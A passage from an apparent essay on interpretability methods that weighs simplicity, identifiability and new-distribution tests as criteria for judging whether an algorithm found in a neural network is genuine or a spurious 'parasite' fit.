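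Simplicity handles the page table better, because the rule for reading a page is short. But it is hard to decide how much complexity to allow in return for a better fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compares this to an older debate about probes, small programs that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the network. Researchers proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise random labels, or counting the length of its description along with its errors, but they never agreed on a standard. Simplicity also does not exclude parasites, since the map from gender to verbs needs only one subtraction.

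The third requirement, identifiability, is that the tests rule out rival algorithms. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that many algorithms can fit the same network, and that a single algorithm can fit different parts of it. When rivals fit equally well, as they did with the flexible maps in the experiment with $A$, $B$ and $C$, a researcher has no grounds for choosing between them. The carry feature also fails such a test, because the same difference between inputs could change the sum by any number from 1 to 10. But Sutter and colleagues point out that even an alignment with no rivals can be a parasite. A search may also find no rivals only because it considered a single algorithm.

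Tests on new distributions follow the principle of independent mechanisms most closely, because they change the inputs and leave the network alone. How much they reveal depends on which inputs change. New names exposed the map for the untrained model, but new nouns did not expose the link between food and sentiment. To detect that link, a researcher could keep the adjectives the same and change only the topic, without touching the activations. If "The concert was impressive" and "The breakfast was impressive" get the same judgement, the topic does not control sentiment in the way the alignment implies.
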